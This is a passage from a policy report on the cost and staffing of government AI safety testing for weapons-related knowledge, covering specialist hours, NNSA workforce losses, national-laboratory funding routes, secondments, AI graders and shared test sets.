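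The hourly rate affects the cost more than any other assumption. At $300 an hour, the unclassified set would cost $1.48 million, nearly 15% of CAISSI's allocation, and would cover only one field. The tester would also have to replace many of the questions as models improved.

A government could pay a million dollars if it wanted to. The 3,800 hours of specialists' time are harder to get. That is about a year of full-time work for two people, but two people can't do it, because the specialists who set the baseline must not have written the questions. Most of these specialists also have other jobs. If each could spare four hours a week, the tester would need 19 of them for a year to produce one set of questions.

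### How outsiders pay a national laboratory

Congress funds DOE's programmes, which fund projects at the national laboratories, and the scientists charge their hours to those projects. A physicist who spends a week testing a chatbot therefore needs a funded project to charge that week to.

When another agency wants a DOE laboratory scientist's time, it usually signs an agreement with DOE for a Strategic Partnership Project. The agency pays the full cost of the work, including the scientist's salary and benefits and a share of the laboratory's buildings, security and management. Before approving the project, DOE checks that it won't interfere with the department's own programmes or compete unfairly with private companies. The competition rule probably makes it easier to justify using the laboratories for nuclear tests than for biological ones, because firms like Signature Science already sell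 biology questions.

A company can pay a laboratory in the same way, or share the costs under a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement like the one between CAISSI and Scale. Laboratory directors can also spend a limited share of the budget on research they choose. Los Alamos paid for its insulin study from its own research funds.

The 2024 agreement between DOE and Commerce uses none of these routes and transfers no money, so Commerce can request a test but can't pay for priority. A DOE manager who agrees gives up some of the work her superiors will judge her on, and the result mainly helps another department.

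Commerce could pay under a separate agreement. Assuming a laboratory scientist costs $450,000 a year including overheads, five would cost $2.25 million, which is more than a fifth of CAISSI's allocation but less than one dollar in every 10,000 of the $25 billion budget NNSA oversees. It therefore makes financial sense for NNSA to fund the testing, which also protects the work from CAISSI's troubles. But the testing then depends on the priorities of NNSA, which is short of federal staff.

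### The staff NNSA lost

GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, published in October 2026, reports that NNSA's federal workforce had fallen by 236 people, or 11.9%, from a peak of 1,991 early in fiscal 2025. Defense Daily puts the workforce at 1,755 in the second quarter of fiscal 2026. NNSA hired very few people for about a year, and many employees retired or resigned. The losses included nuclear engineers and contract specialists. NNSA had begun to rebuild its workforce in 2024 but halted workforce planning and limited hiring in response to presidential directives in early 2025.

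The scientists who design warheads at Los Alamos and Livermore work for NNSA's contractors, not for the agency itself. NNSA oversees about 70,000 contractor employees, including most of the specialists who could judge a model's answers. The contractor workforce seems to be growing, because GAO counted more than 55,000 in 2024. But many of the 70,000 are technicians, guards or factory workers, so the total is a poor guide to how many could write a test question on weapon design.

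Losing federal staff can still slow down AI testing. Federal employees decide which projects to fund and approve the laboratories' work for outsiders, and contract specialists handle the paperwork. Each federal employee oversaw about 31 contractor employees in 2024 and about 40 by 2026, if GAO counted the same way both times. Overworked officials can easily put off a request to lend a physicist to another department.

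The contractors have had trouble keeping people too. FEDmanager's *NNSA Must Budget for More Staff* reports GAO findings that attrition among their staff spiked at higher rates than in the federal government overall, and mentions long delays in approving changes to pay and benefits. Although the contractors are private employers, a laboratory that wants to match a company's offer may still have to wait for government approval.

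NNSA may not know how many scientists it needs. In July 2026 GAO recommended that the agency complete a comprehensive analysis of the workforce behind its science and engineering facilities (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Urges NNSA to Assess Workforce Needs, Update ST&E Facility Investment Plans*). Until it does, NNSA will have trouble judging how many scientists it can spare for AI testing.

### Why there are so few of them

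Governments stopped training people for much of this work decades ago. Someone who joined the American biological weapons programme at 25 in its last year, 1969, would now be 82. The last American nuclear explosive test was in 1992, so the youngest scientists who worked on one are approaching retirement. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2023, so new staff can no longer gain experience with the agents at the plants that destroyed them.

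Testers may not need veterans of these programmes. A younger warhead designer has studied the old nuclear tests and uses the simulations that replaced them, and can probably recognise a wrong answer as well as a veteran can. But the supply of these designers depends on the government's weapons laboratories, which train them for their own work and grow slowly.

The months it takes to get a clearance and the limits on government pay narrow the choice further. The general federal pay scale tops out just under $200,000 a year. Agencies can pay some specialists more, but AI companies can usually outbid them and offer shares as well. A biologist who understands both pathogens and language models is as useful to a developer as to a government, because developers also have to decide whether a new model is safe to release. At an assumed cost of $250,000 per employee, CAISI's allocation would support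 40 people and leave nothing for contracts. By comparison, AISI reports more than 100 technical staff.

The testers can't avoid this competition by using contractors, because developers hire the same firms, including Signature Science. Serving both lets a firm employ more specialists than either would support alone, which helps the government when demand is low. But demand for these experts rises when several companies are about to release models, and a customer with a $3 million spending ceiling for its suppliers is unlikely to get priority.

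### Weapons modernisation and the laboratories' own AI work

NNSA has its largest workload since the Cold War, according to GAO, and is overseeing a two-decade, $200 billion effort to modernise nuclear weapons and their supporting facilities. That programme needs the designers, engineers and materials scientists who would be best at judging a model's answers about nuclear weapons. A laboratory director whose warhead project is behind schedule would find it hard to justify assigning a physicist to test AI models.

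The laboratories also have their own AI projects. Congress gave DOE $150 million through 2026 to work with industry on AI models for science, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. That is 15 times CAISI's annual allocation. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research, and Sandia is developing AI tools to detect threats and support decisions in nuclear command and control.

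These projects probably make the shortage worse in the short run. Like testers, they need the rare scientists who know both weapons work and AI, and those scientists may prefer building a tool for colleagues to marking answers. In the longer run the projects could help, because physicists who use a language model every day learn how it fails, and the laboratories are acquiring secure systems that already run advanced models.

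The partnerships also make a laboratory less independent of the companies whose models it tests, because a negative finding could embarrass a partner it relies on for its own research. NNSA's interest in protecting weapons secrets is still a strong reason to report such a finding.

Britain is creating a similar competitor for biologists. In October 2026 the government announced an independent nonprofit with £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, largely in computing and model credits (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). Its first task is to use AI to detect outbreaks and speed up vaccines and treatments. Dstl is a partner in the wider initiative. The government wants the lab to attract leading talent from industry and universities, as UK AISI does. Given the choice, many virologists would rather use AI models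 to develop vaccines than test them for danger. In a few years, though, the lab may have trained people whom UK AISI can hire.

### Ways to stretch a small supply

Secondments would let specialists work in the testers' offices without giving up their careers. UK AISI already lists secondment as a way to join, and American law lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and national laboratories for up to two years at a time. A secondee can also take what she has learned about AI back to her laboratory. But secondments don't increase the number of specialists, and the NNSA figures suggest that the laboratories' overseers have few people to spare. A nuclear physicist on loan to the Commerce Department would also need an approved room and computer there before she could use most of what she knows.

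A standing pool of experts cleared in advance would deal with the delay in getting clearances. A respected precedent is JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists that has advised the American government on classified defence questions since 1960. A tester could recruit 30 specialists and call on each for ten days a year. At $150 an hour this would be cheap, at $360,000, but it would provide only 2,400 hours, not enough for the 600-question set. A pool is better suited to judging a worrying transcript in the 30 days before a release than to building tests. Its members would also need regular work on AI models, because a person who sees one transcript a year won't know what is unusual.

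CAISSI's agreements with its five suppliers work partly like such a pool, but they don't reserve anyone's time, so a supplier can send only the experts who are free that week.

AI graders save the most hours. Comparing 30 models on the 600 questions would produce 18,000 answers. At ten minutes each, specialists would need 3,000 hours to mark them, at a cost of $450,000. If two specialists each marked a sample of 600 answers and an AI grader that agreed with them marked the rest, the specialists would need only 200 hours, at a cost of $30,000. AISI included this kind of calibration in its £950,000 tender.

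If 1% of the answers give seriously dangerous help, a sample of 600 contains only about six of them. A grader that catches all six could still miss many others, because one that catches only 61% of dangerous answers would catch all six about one time in 20 (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). Having specialists mark more of the answers that look alarming helps, but a dangerous answer may look harmless. A grader may also reject a correct method that its rubric left out, as in the chocolate test. Specialists therefore still have to write the rubric, settle the hard cases and repeat the check whenever a new model answers in a new way.

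Governments can also share test sets. On the assumptions above, the American, British and European testers would together spend $2.2 million and 11,400 specialist hours if each paid for a separate unclassified set in the same field.

If they divided the writing, each could get the full set of questions for about a third of the effort, or three times as many for the same effort.

Each extra copy of the questions makes a leak more likely, and a leak would spoil the test for everyone. The testers could each keep 100 questions private and watch for models that do much better on the shared ones. Nuclear questions would mostly stay out of the exchange, because American law restricts them and the European AI Office has no treaty like the one between Britain and the United States.

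Sharing also can't replace a country's own specialists. A tester without them could run the shared questions and get a score, but it couldn't spot a wrong official answer, follow up on a suspicious reply or explain to ministers what the score means.
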